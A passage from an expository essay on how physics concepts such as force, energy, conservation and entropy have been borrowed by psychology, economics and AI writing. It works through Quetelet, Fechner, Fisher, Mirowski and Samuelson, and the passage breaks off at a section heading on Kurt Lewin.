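# Physics Terms Borrowed by Theories of Mind, Society and AI Governance

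## What a physics term claims when it is borrowed

Since the early nineteenth century, people who study mind and society have used words from physics to describe them. The Belgian astronomer Adolphe Quetelet proposed a "social physics" in the 1830s. Later, economists borrowed "equilibrium" and "energy", psychologists borrowed "force", and the founders of cybernetics borrowed "entropy" in the 1940s. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now speak of scaling laws, phase transitions and an intelligence explosion. Some of these borrowings came with an equation and measurements, and a few have led to accurate predictions. Others consist only of the word, and readers can rarely tell from the word which kind of borrowing it is.

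Most of the physics involved is school physics. This section still goes through it slowly, because the part a borrower leaves out is usually a basic one, such as a unit or the reason a total stays fixed.

### Force, energy and a falling ball

A physical quantity is an attribute whose amounts people can put in order, add together and measure in units. Length is a simple example, since a 2-metre rod and a 3-metre rod laid end to end span 5 metres. A unit is an agreed amount of the attribute, and the number in a measurement is the ratio of the measured amount to that unit.

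In Newton's mechanics, force is what changes a body's motion. It equals mass times acceleration, or F = ma. If mass is in kilograms and acceleration is in metres per second per second, force is in newtons. Near the ground, gravity accelerates a falling body at about 9.8 m/s², which physicists write as g, so it pulls on a 1 kg ball with a force of about 9.8 newtons.

F = ma predicts nothing until somebody specifies the force. *Knowledge Transfer Across Scientific Disciplines* (Humphreys, 2019) calls such an equation a theoretical template, because F is a blank that a physicist fills with one function for gravity and another for a stretched spring. The blank must contain the total force, which is the vector sum of the separate forces and so takes their directions into account. If nobody can say what adding two forces means, F = ma does not apply, so a writer who speaks of social or mental forces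 should give a rule for adding them.

Energy is the capacity to do work, and work is force times distance. Lifting the ball 5 metres against its weight takes 9.8 newtons × 5 metres = 49 joules. Held at that height, the ball has 49 joules of potential energy (the formula is mgh, mass times g times height). A moving body has kinetic energy, ½mv², where v is its speed. Conservation of energy means that the total in an isolated system stays the same while energy passes from one form to another. So when someone lets go of the ball, and air resistance is small enough to ignore, all 49 joules have become kinetic energy by the time it reaches the ground:

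½ × 1 kg × v² = 49 J, so v² = 98 and v ≈ 9.9 m/s.

That prediction depended on the total energy staying fixed and on measurements that anybody can make before dropping the ball, without knowing how fast it will land. Height and g are enough to predict the speed, since the mass cancels out and a 10 kg ball lands just as fast. Someone who knew only that the ball had "a lot of energy" at the top could predict that it would land "fast", and would be right more or less whatever happened.

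The numbers also make it possible to show that a claim is wrong. The ball had only 49 joules, so it could not have landed at 12 m/s, which would need 72. If it lands at 9.5 m/s, its kinetic energy is about 45 joules, and the other 4 must have gone elsewhere, mostly into stirring and slightly warming the air. James Joule did this kind of accounting in the 1840s, when he used falling weights to turn a paddle in a tank of water and measured how much the water warmed.

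How far such accounting can go depends on the subject matter. *Physics Envy*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, contrasts a planet's orbit, which a few numbers describe completely, with its surface, which needs a long description, partly in words. Electrons are all alike, but unemployed people differ from one another, and who counts as unemployed is a matter of convention. That is a fair reason to expect fewer sharp laws about people, but it doesn't prove that there are none. The individual collisions in a gas are also numerous and irregular, yet the gas's pressure and temperature follow simple laws.

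### Why some totals stay fixed and entropy grows

For the ball, a line of calculus is enough to show where conservation comes from. Its energy is E = ½mv² + mgh. While the ball moves, its height h changes at the rate v and its velocity v changes at the rate −g. Suppose that g itself might also drift over time. Then

dE/dt = −mgv + mgv + mh(dg/dt) = mh(dg/dt).

The first two terms cancel, and the rest is zero as long as gravity is the same at all times. If gravity were half as strong on Tuesdays, one could lift the ball on a Tuesday for 24.5 joules, drop it on Wednesday for 49, and gain 24.5 joules from nothing. When a law is the same at all times, physicists say it is symmetric under shifts in time. In 1918 the mathematician Emmy Noether proved that each continuous symmetry yields a conserved quantity in any system whose equations of motion follow from a principle of least action. The fundamental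 theories of physics describe such systems. The conserved quantity is energy for shifts in time and momentum for shifts in space.

Anyone who describes attention, money or intelligence as "conserved" is making a strong claim, and needs a symmetry or some substitute for one to support it. For money, the substitute might be a bookkeeping rule that trades move coins between people and nobody mints or destroys any during the period in question.

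Thermodynamic entropy has units too, joules per kelvin, but its total does not stay fixed. It measures how many microscopic arrangements of a system fit what an observer can measure from outside, such as its volume and temperature. The formula is S = k ln W, where W is the number of arrangements and k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. According to the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of an isolated system does not decrease. This follows largely from counting arrangements. If 100 gas molecules move freely in a box, the chance of finding all of them in the left half at a given moment is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰. A real box holds vastly more molecules, so the chance is far smaller.

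Like conservation, the second law rules out specific events. Heat Q entering a body at absolute temperature T raises the body's entropy by Q/T. If 100 joules pass from a large block at 400 kelvins to another at 300, the hot block loses 0.25 joules per kelvin of entropy, the cold one gains 0.33, and the total rises by about 0.08. The reverse flow would lower the total by the same amount, so it does not happen by itself. A freezer moves heat from cold to warm, but it uses electricity and warms the kitchen, so the total still rises.

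Writers who borrow the second law of thermodynamics often drop the word "isolated", which removes most of the law's content. A city takes in fuel and food and gives off heat, so order can grow there without violating the law, and the law does not imply decay. Some writers also mean the entropy Claude Shannon defined for probability distributions, whose formula resembles Boltzmann's but does not involve joules or kelvins.

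### Numbers that rank and numbers that measure

People can easily assign numbers to things without measuring an amount of anything. In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted scales into four types, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains with examples. Numbers are only labels on a nominal scale, while on an ordinal scale they give an order. The Mohs scale, for example, is ordinal. It ranks minerals by hardness from 1 to 10, but the step from 3 to 4 need not equal the step from 8 to 9. An interval scale, such as Celsius, has equal steps but an arbitrary zero. A ratio scale, such as kilograms, metres or kelvins, has a true zero, and "twice as much" has a meaning only on this type of scale. Water at 60 °C is about a tenth hotter than water at 30 °C, not twice as hot, because the two temperatures are 333 and 303 kelvins.

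The distinction affects simple arithmetic. Suppose two patients in one group score 1 and 5 on an ordinal scale of well-being, and two in another group score 2 and 3. The first group has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. But an ordinal scale fixes only the order, so a researcher could just as well relabel the levels 1, 2, 3 and 5 as 1, 4, 4.5 and 5. The second group would then have the higher average, 4.25 against 3, even though nothing about the patients has changed.

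Stevens also defined measurement as "the assignment of numerals to objects or events according to rule". Cosma Shalizi points out in a review of Joel Michell's book *Measurement in Psychology* that, by this definition, social security numbers are measurements of people. Michell, an Australian psychologist, has spent much of his career attacking the definition. His *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology* (1997) defines a quantity as an attribute whose amounts are ordered and additive, so that a larger amount consists of smaller ones. Otto Hölder proved in 1901 that if an attribute has this structure and no gaps, the ratio of any two amounts is a real number. Measuring means estimating such a ratio. Logic doesn't guarantee that every attribute has this structure, so the claim that a particular attribute has it is an empirical hypothesis that may be false. Scientists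 therefore need to test whether an attribute is a quantity and then build an instrument to measure it. Producing numbers completes only the second task.

According to Michell, psychologists went straight to building measuring instruments without first testing whether mental attributes are quantities. Of 44 psychology books Michell checked, 39 defined measurement on Stevens's pattern, and none gave a definition close to the one physicists use. In a later paper, *Normal Science, Pathological Science and Psychometrics*, Michell charged more bluntly that nobody had ever critically tested the quantity hypothesis, on which mental measurement rests. Psychometricians answer that they routinely check their statistical models of test answers against data, and that this tests the hypothesis together with the model's other assumptions. That is true, but a good fit doesn't show which of those assumptions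 are responsible for it.

Michell did not require psychologists to show that mental attributes are quantities by a direct test, like laying rods end to end to add their lengths. Temperature and density can't be tested that way either, and the evidence that they are quantities is indirect. Michell later made the stronger claim that many human attributes are ordinal by nature. One example is a scale of independence in old age, whose levels run from climbing stairs through bathing and dressing to bowel control. Michell reasons that losing the ability to climb stairs and losing the ability to bathe are different kinds of loss, so there is no fact about which is larger.

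Larroulet Philippi (2024), in *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?*, finds this argument inconclusive. A psychologist may take independence to be an underlying condition that explains the separate abilities, and that condition could be a quantity even though the abilities differ in kind. If independence were only the set of abilities, two people who lost them in different orders could not even be ranked. The optimists' favourite precedent is temperature, which people first experienced only as hotter and colder and which became a measured quantity after centuries of work on theory and instruments. Larroulet Philippi still leaves the burden of proof with the optimists. Michell's earlier and more modest point also holds, since a precedent shows that a ranking can become a measurement but not that a particular ranking has become one.

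Writers on AI now face the same objection. Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, observes that an IQ score locates a person relative to a reference group and has no zero, so someone who scores 140 does not have twice the intelligence of someone who scores 70. Brock criticizes talk of "linearly increasing intelligence", which assumes equal steps that nobody has established. The objection does not apply to things AI researchers can count directly, such as arithmetic operations or hours of work, nor is it a reason to doubt that one system can do more than another.

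### Borrowing a word, an equation or the physics itself

A physics term can enter a new field in three ways. Metaphorical use takes the word without its equation or measurements, as when a journalist writes that pressure is building inside a political party. A formal analogy keeps the equation but gives its symbols new meanings. Literal application keeps the equation and its physical meaning, so an engineer who measures the heat given off by a computer is doing thermodynamics, whatever the computer is computing. Authors cause confusion when they argue for one of these uses and then draw conclusions that require another, for instance by treating the fit of a borrowed equation as evidence that a society really has a temperature.

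Formal analogies can be very good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* gives the example of Ohm's law and Poiseuille's law. In Ohm's law, the voltage difference along a wire equals current times resistance, and in Poiseuille's law, the pressure difference along a pipe equals the liquid's flow rate times a constant. The equations have the same form, and every symbol in both stands for a measurable quantity. Engineers have used a similar analogy to predict stresses in a planned structure from measurements of flowing water.

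The philosopher Mary Hesse gave the best-known account of how such comparisons work, using terms that John Maynard Keynes had introduced in 1921. The positive analogy is what the two systems are known to share, and the negative analogy is how they are known to differ. The neutral analogy consists of the features of the first system that may or may not have a counterpart in the second, and investigating these can lead to a discovery. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its colour, crooked path and power to melt metal. Pointed metal attracted the laboratory fluid, but nobody knew whether it attracted lightning, so Franklin proposed an experiment to find out.

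The negative analogy needs as much attention. Physicists once developed the theory of heat conduction by comparing heat to a fluid, whose total amount stays fixed. They later found that heat is not conserved, because work can turn into heat and heat into work. Hesse concluded that the analogy had become unacceptable, since conservation was central to the theory of fluids. The encyclopedia finds this too strict, because which differences are essential depends on the inference one wants to draw. Later use of the heat conduction equation supports this objection, since engineers still apply it to bodies in which heat moves but does no work, and the total amount of heat does stay fixed in those cases. *The Technology of Analogical Models*, a study of the mechanical comparisons behind the economist Irving Fisher's 1911 theory of money, also faults Hesse's account for neglecting what the negative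 features contribute to building a model.

Some equations are used in so many fields that it makes little sense to compare each new field with the first. Tarja Knuuttila and Andrea Loettgers call them model templates, meaning mathematical structures, with their methods of calculation, joined to a general idea of how parts interact. Their main example is the Ising model, which physicists built to represent a magnet as a grid of elements that each point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. Researchers have since used versions of it to model disordered magnetic alloys and memory in networks of neurons. The general idea explains why the model looks applicable to anything whose parts influence one another, including people, but it does not establish that the model describes them correctly.

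Humphreys has a stricter test for that, which is to check whether the assumptions used to derive the equation hold in the new field. One template for the growth of networks assumes that a newcomer links to an existing member with a probability proportional to the links the member already has. This produces a power law, a distribution in which a few members hold a great many links. Other processes also produce power laws, so finding one in the data is weak evidence of how it arose. In 2005 the physicist Sidney Redner tested the assumption on more than a million citations in the journal *Physical Review* and found that it held for papers with up to a hundred citations. Many who apply the template elsewhere have skipped this step. Wide adoption can't replace it, because fields also choose models by taste. Herfeld, in *Model Transfer in Science*, notes that economists have been more welcoming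 to imports that fit their existing commitments, such as the concept of equilibrium.

In *Models on the Move*, Bradley and Thébault (2019) turn the same thought into a rule for what they call model migration. Every model contains idealisations, simplifications that are strictly false, and scientists accept them for reasons specific to the original field. When the model moves to a new field, its idealisations need a new justification, which Bradley and Thébault call re-sanctioning. For example, physicists may treat the molecules of a thin gas as colliding only two at a time because collisions among three or more are rare at low density. Traders have no density in that sense, so a model that treats people exchanging money like colliding molecules needs a different argument for trades between two parties, perhaps that larger deals break down into pairs. Bradley and Thébault ask sceptics not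 to reject a model merely because its old justification doesn't carry over. They also want those who import a model to talk to specialists in the new field, but don't think a conflict with that field's usual practices should automatically rule the model out.

Their more successful example comes from biology. In 2012 Remco Bouckaert and colleagues applied a model for tracing virus outbreaks to the vocabularies of 103 Indo-European languages, to locate the family's homeland. Languages borrow words from their neighbours, which can distort a family tree. The team removed the known borrowings and ran simulations to show that the method stayed reliable if not too many others remained. They also tested it on the Romance languages, and it correctly placed their origin at Rome. For the whole family it pointed to Anatolia, which other scholars dispute. Re-sanctioning makes a model worth considering,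 but researchers still have to check its conclusions against other evidence.

### Five questions for a borrowed term

Put together, these arguments come down to five questions that one can ask of any term or equation taken from physics.

1. What do researchers measure, independently of what they want to explain? If the only sign of a strong "force" is the behaviour that the force is supposed to cause, the explanation is circular.
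2. What does the relation rule out? An equation with enough adjustable constants can match almost any data after the fact.
3. If something is conserved, why? The answer may be a symmetry, a bookkeeping rule or a mathematical proof, but a total that merely looked steady in past data can change tomorrow.
4. Does the model beat a plain statistical rival on new data? The rival can be as simple as a straight line through past observations, and the test has to be an out-of-sample prediction, a forecast checked against data that nobody used to build or fit the model.
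5. Which assumptions did the borrowers justify again in the new field? For a purely metaphorical use there may be none to justify, and then the word cannot lend its physics to any conclusion.

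## 1830–1914: The average man, measured sensation and economic energy

Thomas Hobbes, who met Galileo in 1636, tried to explain human desire and aversion as small motions inside the body, but had no way to measure those motions. In the 1820s Auguste Comte used the name "social physics" for a science of the invariable laws of society, and reportedly switched to "sociology" after Quetelet used the same name for a statistical programme. Quetelet, the psychologist Gustav Fechner and the mathematical economists of the late nineteenth century borrowed equations from physics as well as words.

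### Quetelet's average man

An astronomer who measures a star's position repeatedly gets slightly different readings. If many small, independent disturbances cause the differences, the readings form a bell-shaped curve around the true position, with small errors common and large ones rare. Astronomers called this the law of error, and statisticians now call it the normal distribution. Quetelet learned the theory behind it from French mathematicians in 1823, when he visited Paris to prepare for building an observatory in Brussels. As Jahoda explains in *Quetelet and the emergence of the behavioral sciences* (2015), Quetelet then treated the differences between people like errors of measurement. He held that the mean reflected a constant cause and that accidental causes scattered individuals around it.

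In 1846 Quetelet fitted a normal curve to the chest measurements of 5,738 Scottish soldiers, which ran from 33 to 48 inches. Stigler (2019), in *Data Have a Limited Shelf Life*, traced the numbers to an army uniform contractor's table, published in an Edinburgh medical journal in 1817. Quetelet had added up the table wrongly. It covered 5,732 men, of whom 168, not 92, measured 44 inches. The corrected counts have a mean of 39.85 inches and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 2.07. A normal curve with those values predicts about 1,090 men at 40 inches, where the contractor counted 1,082, and about 350 at 43 inches, where he counted 313.

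Francis Galton reprinted the comparison in *Hereditary Genius* in 1869 and called the agreement marvellous. *Was Quetelet's Average Man Normal?* (Gallagher, 2020) applied eight modern tests to Quetelet's figures, and six gave strong evidence against a normal distribution. With the corrected figures, five still did. But with more than five thousand men, a test can detect very small departures from normality, and counts in whole inches cannot follow a smooth curve exactly. The curve still describes the chest measurements well for most practical purposes.

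Landau and Lazarsfeld, in the encyclopedia article *Quetelet, Adolphe*, describe how Quetelet compared the heights of 100,000 French conscripts with the theoretical curve. The heights departed from the curve around the minimum for service, and Quetelet concluded that some 2,000 men had escaped the army by making themselves appear too short. This is a convincing use of a borrowed equation, since there is no biological reason for heights to depart from the curve exactly at a legal limit.

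Crime attracted much more attention than chests. *Research on the Propensity for Crime at Different Ages*, which Quetelet published in 1831, gives these figures for the French assize courts:

| Year | People accused | Crimes against persons | Crimes against property | Convicted per 100 accused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1826 | 6,988 | 1,907 | 5,081 | 62 |
| 1827 | 6,929 | 1,911 | 5,018 | 61 |
| 1828 | 7,396 | 1,844 | 5,552 | 61 |
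| 1829 | 7,373 | 1,791 | 5,582 | 61 |

From these figures, Quetelet forecast that 1830 would again have one accused person for every 4,463 inhabitants and 61 convictions for every 100 accused. In his preface to the 1842 English edition, *A Treatise on Man and the Development of His Faculties*, he reported that the courts had charged some 7,000 to 8,000 people every year since the records began. So the forecast held, at least roughly. But it assumed only that the next year would resemble the last few, which requires no physics. Quetelet had also said in advance that a different result would mean the causes had unexpectedly changed, so a failed forecast would not have counted against the law.

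Large numbers produce much of this steadiness by themselves. If each of France's 32 million inhabitants had had an independent 1 in 4,463 chance of facing trial in a given year, the yearly total would typically have differed from its average of about 7,170 by 85, the square root of that average. The actual totals differed from the average by 180 to 240. Crime was therefore steadier than readers expected of people with free will, but less steady than it would have been if each person's chance were independent. In the 1870s the German economist Wilhelm Lexis made this comparison for many social statistics and found that hardly any, apart from the ratio of boys to girls at birth, were as steady as independent chances would make them.

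Quetelet wanted to study crimes but could only count accusations. He admitted that accusations could stand in for crimes only if the ratio of known to unknown crimes stayed nearly fixed, and he took the steady number of accusations as confirmation that it did. A fixed number of police and judges might have produced the same steadiness. Courts also differed in how often they convicted, with Rouen convicting 71 of every 100 people accused and Limoges and Montpellier about 52.

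Quetelet was clear, at least sometimes, that none of these averages acts on anybody. He called the average man "a fictitious being" and wrote that any application of the laws to one particular person must be "essentially false", just as nobody can read the date of their own death from a mortality table. A steady total does not show that people face similar risks. If one French person in twenty had had a 1 in 223 chance of facing trial, and everybody else had had none, the yearly totals would have been just as large and steady.

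The English historian Henry Buckle ignored this caution. In 1857 he used Quetelet's figures to argue that a given state of society requires a certain number of suicides, and that neither love of life nor fear of another world can check this "irresistible" law. Jahoda reports that the philosopher John Venn rejected as fatalism the idea that social events happen independently of human motives. Venn was right, because individual acts determine the average. If somebody talks a friend out of a burglary, nothing pushes a stranger to commit one in its place, and that year's total is lower by one.

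Quetelet encouraged the mistake by repeatedly using the language of mechanics. He compared the average man's place in society to the centre of gravity in a body. In mechanics, the forces that the parts of a body exert on one another cancel in pairs, so the centre of gravity moves as if the whole mass were there and only outside forces acted on it. Quetelet identified no social equivalent of mass or outside force, and gave no reason why people's influences on one another should cancel. He also expected to find "principles of conservation" in society, and asked whether humanity had always possessed the same quantity of "living force", an old name for energy of motion, but he proposed no way to measure it.

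The propensity for crime was the closest thing to a force in Quetelet's system. It was the probability that a person of a given age or sex would commit a crime. According to Landau and Lazarsfeld, Quetelet distinguished an apparent propensity, calculated from crime rates, from a real propensity that causes those rates and can be known only by its effects. The explanation is circular because the real propensity is inferred from the crime rates it is supposed to explain.

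Critics also attacked the step from many averages to one average person. In 1843 the mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot pointed out that averaging the sides of several right-angled triangles generally does not produce a right-angled triangle. For example, triangles with sides 3, 4, 5 and 12, 5, 13 average to 7.5, 4.5 and 9, but 7.5² + 4.5² is 76.5, while 9² is 81. A person with average height, weight and limbs might likewise be impossible. A bell curve also does not prove that a population has a single type. A star has one true position, but the soldiers came from eleven militias, whose men may have differed in build, and Stigler notes that Quetelet never compared them.

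Quetelet's statistical tables lasted longer than his borrowings from mechanics. He broke crime down by age, sex and education, sometimes several at once, and found that the accused were most numerous between the ages of 21 and 25. Criminologists still find that offending peaks in youth.

The American economist Henry Carey borrowed gravitation. His *Principles of Social Science* (1858–59) describes people as the molecules of society, which attract one another in direct proportion to their mass and in inverse proportion to the distance between them. Newton's law uses the square of the distance instead. Carey gave no unit of social attraction and no data that could have decided between the two versions, so his use was still metaphorical. Researchers in the following century tested equations of this form on trade.

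### Fechner's measurement of sensation

Fechner, who had been a professor of physics at Leipzig, at least had experiments to start from. His colleague Ernst Weber had asked people to compare weights and found that the smallest difference they could notice was roughly a fixed fraction of the weight. Someone who can just tell 102 grams from 100 will need 204 grams to notice a difference from 200. If I is the intensity of the stimulus and c is the fraction, here 0.02, the just-noticeable difference is

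ΔI = cI.

In *Elements of Psychophysics* (1860) Fechner added an assumption, which was that every just-noticeable difference adds the same amount of sensation. A step in sensation, ΔS, is then proportional to ΔI/I. Treating the steps as very small gives

dS = k dI/I,

where k is a constant. Fechner set sensation to zero at the threshold I₀, the weakest stimulus a person can detect, and added up the steps from there:

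S = k ln(I/I₀).

In the example, going from 100 to 200 grams takes 35 steps (ln 2/ln 1.02), and going from 200 to 400 grams takes another 35, because the logarithm turns equal ratios into equal differences. If the threshold is 1 gram and S counts steps, k is about 50.5. Then 100 grams produces 233 units of sensation and 200 grams produces 268, so doubling the weight makes it feel only 15 percent heavier. The formula resembles Boltzmann's, but Fechner's k is only a number of noticeable steps.

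Weber's part of this is a good empirical law. It rules out, for example, that people notice the same 2 grams at 100 grams and at 1,000. It holds approximately for many senses at middling intensities and fails near the threshold, which is unfortunately where Fechner started counting. The assumption that the steps are equal has much weaker support, because an experiment that finds the smallest noticeable difference doesn't reveal how large that difference feels. In 1874 the philosopher Franz Brentano suggested that each step might instead add an equal proportion of the existing sensation. In that case

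dS/S = n dI/I, and so S = aIⁿ,

with a and n constant. Weber's data fit this power law exactly as well as they fit Fechner's logarithm.

Other critics doubted that sensation has amounts at all. William James wrote in 1890 that the feeling of pink is surely not a portion of the feeling of scarlet. A 200-gram weight consists of two 100-gram weights, but nobody finds two weaker sensations inside a stronger one. Psychologists came to call this the quantity objection, and Michell's demand for evidence that mental attributes are quantities is a modern version of it. The precedent of temperature, which Fechner's defenders could cite, shows only that sensation might be a quantity.

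The dispute continued into the 1930s, when a British committee of physicists and psychologists spent years considering whether sensation can be measured and could not agree. Stevens wrote his very broad definition of measurement partly in answer to that committee. In the 1950s he also replaced Fechner's law with a power law, based on new evidence from asking people to give numbers to their sensations. If an experimenter called one light 10, a light that seemed twice as bright should get 20. The averaged answers followed S = aIⁿ, with n about 0.33 for brightness, about 1 for the length of a line and about 3.5 for electric shock. With these exponents, doubling the perceived brightness requires eight times the light, but doubling the felt strength of a shock requires only 22 percent more current.

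Stevens had a way to check the power law without asking people for numbers. People can adjust a sound until it seems as loud as a light seems bright, or squeeze a handgrip as hard as a sound seems loud. If both sensations follow power laws, the matching settings should too, with an exponent equal to the ratio of the two original exponents. Experiments confirmed these out-of-sample predictions fairly well, which shows that people use numbers consistently across the senses.

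The matching experiments are compatible with either Stevens's scale or Fechner's. Suppose that both sensations are logarithms of their stimuli, with constants k₁ and k₂. Setting k₁ ln(I/I₀) equal to k₂ ln(J/J₀) makes J proportional to I raised to the power k₁/k₂, which is again a power law. The experiments establish a relation between two physical stimuli, which engineers who design displays or sound equipment can use without deciding whether one brightness is really twice another.

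### Utility in the place of energy

Fechner's equation has the same logarithmic form as one Daniel Bernoulli derived for money in 1738. Bernoulli assumed that a small gain brings satisfaction in inverse proportion to the wealth a person already has. From the 1870s, economists made this kind of reasoning central to their subject. William Stanley Jevons in England and Léon Walras in Switzerland explained prices by marginal utility, the extra satisfaction from a little more of a good. Both compared their equations with mechanics, and Jevons likened exchange to the balance of a lever.

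The most explicit comparison is in Irving Fisher's *Mathematical investigations in the theory of value and prices*, which was in substance a Yale doctoral thesis of 1891 and which Fisher presented to the Connecticut Academy in April 1892. Hardly any writer on economics, Fisher remarked, fails to compare it with mechanics. Fisher did so line by line:

| In mechanics | In economics |
|---|---|
| A particle | An individual |
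| Space | Commodity |
| Force | Marginal utility or disutility |
| Work | Disutility |
| Energy | Utility |
| Work or energy = force × space | Disutility or utility = marginal utility × commodity |
| Equilibrium where net energy is greatest | Equilibrium where gain is greatest |

Disutility is the trouble of producing something or the sacrifice of paying for it. To see how the table works, suppose that the marginal utility of bread, in dollars' worth, is 10 − x after someone has bought x loaves, and that a loaf costs 4 dollars. The shopper gains by buying more as long as 10 − x is more than 4, and so stops at 6 loaves. Total utility is then 42, total disutility 24, and the gain 18. At 5 or 7 loaves the gain would be 17.5. The same calculus finds the point where a driving force of 10 − x newtons balances a steady opposing force of 4 newtons.

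Fisher gave a rule for adding economic forces, which most borrowers of the word "force" never do. Marginal utilities for different goods combine as vectors, and their sum points in the direction in which the person would gain utility fastest. But this direction depends on the units chosen, because bread and wine have no common unit, whereas distances along every axis of physical space do. If marginal utility is 4 per kilogram of bread and 3 per litre of wine, the vector points towards 4 kilograms of bread for every 3 litres of wine. If bread is measured in half-kilograms instead, its marginal utility per unit falls to 2, and the vector points towards 2 half-kilograms, or 1 kilogram, for every 3 litres. The person's tastes and the condition for equilibrium are the same in both cases.

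Fisher thought economists needed only enough psychology to explain economic facts, and he noted that the theory of prices does not require comparing the utilities of two people. He also hoped to measure utility. In a 1925 preface, he announced a first attempt to estimate marginal utility from statistics, which might help set the rates of a progressive income tax.

### The missing conserved quantity

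The table has no row for conservation of energy. In *More Heat than Light* (1989), the historian of economics Philip Mirowski criticized the whole school for this omission. He argued that economists had copied the mathematics of energy physics, substituting utility for potential energy, but had left out the conserved total that gave the physics its content.

If a particle starts from rest under the same two forces as in the bread example, with x now in metres, the forces balance at 6 metres, after doing 42 − 24 = 18 joules of net work on it. That work has become kinetic energy, so the particle passes the balance point at its greatest speed. Without friction it continues to 12 metres, stops and swings back, whereas the shopper stops at 6 loaves. Fisher's "net energy" is the particle's kinetic energy, and a shopper has nothing that corresponds to it. The table also has no mass or velocity,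 so it can be used to locate an equilibrium but not to predict how anyone gets there, or how fast.

To complete the analogy, an economist would need an economic quantity that corresponds to kinetic energy. Mirowski's candidate was expenditure, because price times quantity has the same form as force times distance. The conservation law would then be that utility plus expenditure is constant. This would require a common unit for the two, and every extra dollar of spending would have to lower utility by a dollar's worth. But the shopper's total rises from 0 to 42 + 24 = 66. The total also rises if we count the money left over instead of expenditure. Someone who starts with 30 dollars and buys six loaves ends up with 6 dollars and 42 dollars' worth of bread, a total of 48. The total would stay at 30 only if every loaf were worth exactly its price, and then the shopper would gain nothing by buying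 bread.

Mirowski also stressed a parallel between utility and potential energy. In physics, a force can be derived from a potential energy only if the work done between two points is the same along every route. Economists who use a utility function likewise assume that satisfaction depends on what a person ends up with, not on the order in which they acquired it. The mathematician Vito Volterra raised this problem in a 1906 review, and Vilfredo Pareto, Walras's successor at Lausanne, had to address it. The assumption implies that, once changes in purchasing power are corrected for, a rise in the price of tea affects the demand for coffee exactly as much as an equal rise in the price of coffee affects the demand for tea. Economists test this implication on data.

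Critics of Mirowski replied that maximising something under a constraint is mathematics that does not belong to physics. A person can look for the best affordable basket of goods, or the shortest route home, without anything having to be conserved. Economists also had sources outside physics. Cournot used calculus to find a monopolist's most profitable price in 1838, before physicists had established the conservation of energy, and the idea of utility came from moral philosophy. Donald Walker, a specialist on Walras, rejected the claim that the theory was social physics.

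These replies are strong against the conclusion that the theory is incoherent, since the shopper's best choice is 6 loaves with or without a conserved total. They are weaker against the charge of borrowing, given what Fisher and others wrote. And because the theory has no conserved quantity, economists cannot use the authority of mechanics to support it. The only fixed total in the theory is the budget, which is a bookkeeping rule about money.

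In 1901 Walras sent his book to the physicist Henri Poincaré, hoping for support. Poincaré answered that one can tell whether one satisfaction is greater than another, because one prefers it, but not that it is two or three times as great. He still thought mathematics could be useful here, since temperature had once been in the same position. In his view, a theorist may measure satisfaction on an arbitrary scale, but the final results are meaningless if they depend on the choice of scale. Poincaré also had reservations about Walras's assumption that people are infinitely farsighted.

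### What economists kept

To apply Poincaré's test, suppose that a person's utility from x loaves and y bottles is xy. Loaves cost 1 dollar, bottles cost 2, and the person has 12 dollars to spend, so the best purchase is 6 loaves and 3 bottles. If utility is (xy)² or ln(xy) instead, the ranking of baskets stays the same, and so does the best purchase. But as loaves are added, the marginal utility of bread stays constant on the first scale, rises on the second and falls on the third. Statements about what people choose pass the test because they hold on all three scales. "Marginal utility diminishes", which Jevons and Walras treated as a law, fails because it depends on the scale.

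Pareto began to rebuild the theory on this basis around 1900, and John Hicks and Roy Allen did so systematically in 1934. They needed only an ordinal scale of preference, and replaced marginal utility with the rate at which a person would give up one good for another. In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson went further by starting from choices. In his version, someone who buys one basket when another is affordable should not later buy the second when the first is affordable. Researchers can test this rule by checking whether real shoppers break it. The theory in this form does not require the concept of energy or an amount of satisfaction.

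Samuelson also produced the clearest success among these borrowings. In the 1880s the French chemist Henry Le Chatelier proposed that a system in equilibrium responds to a disturbance by partly offsetting it. Samuelson learned the mathematics behind such principles from Edwin Wilson, a student of the physicist Willard Gibbs, and gave them an economic form in *Foundations of Economic Analysis* (1947). In his version, when the wage changes, a firm that can adjust everything changes its employment at least as much as a firm that cannot change its machines.

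For example, suppose a firm with L workers and K machines produces output worth 10L + 10K − L² − K² + LK dollars, and each worker and each machine costs 4 dollars. Profit is greatest at 6 workers and 6 machines. If the wage falls to 1 dollar while the number of machines stays fixed at 6, the firm does best with 7.5 workers (some part-time). Once it can also buy machines, it moves to 8 workers and 7 machines. In this example, more machines make workers more useful, but the inequality also holds when machines replace workers. The inequality is exact for small changes and needs further conditions for large ones.

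A gas behaves similarly. If the pressure on a volume of air doubles while its temperature stays fixed, the volume halves. If insulation keeps the heat in, the volume falls only to about 61 percent of its original value. For both the firm and the gas, an extra constraint makes the response smaller, and the same theorem about maxima and minima explains why. Wages, workers, pressure and volume can all be measured independently of the prediction, and a larger response under the extra constraint would contradict it. An economist who uses the theorem has to justify separately the assumption that firms maximise profit, but does not have to find an economic counterpart of heat.

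In his 1970 Nobel lecture, Samuelson explained the parallel between wages and pressure, then said there is "nothing more pathetic" than an economist or retired engineer trying to force analogies between physics and economics. He complained that he had had to referee many dreary papers that looked for an economic counterpart to entropy or energy, and gave the "law of conservation of purchasing power" as an example of the resulting nonsense.

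## 1930–1980: Psychological forces and the gravity model of trade

Physicists describe gravity and electromagnetism with fields. A field assigns a quantity to every point in space, such as the force a 1 kg body would feel there. Physicists can use the field at a body's location to predict how the body will start to move. The psychologist Kurt Lewin tried to explain human behaviour in a similar way, working in Berlin from the 1920s and in the United States from 1933. Psychologists still use many of his terms but almost none of his mathematics. In the 1940s, the Princeton astrophysicist John Q. Stewart applied Newton's law of gravitation to the populations of cities. Economists explain trade with a very similar formula, but they have replaced the physical reasoning behind it.

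### Lewin's forces and conflicts

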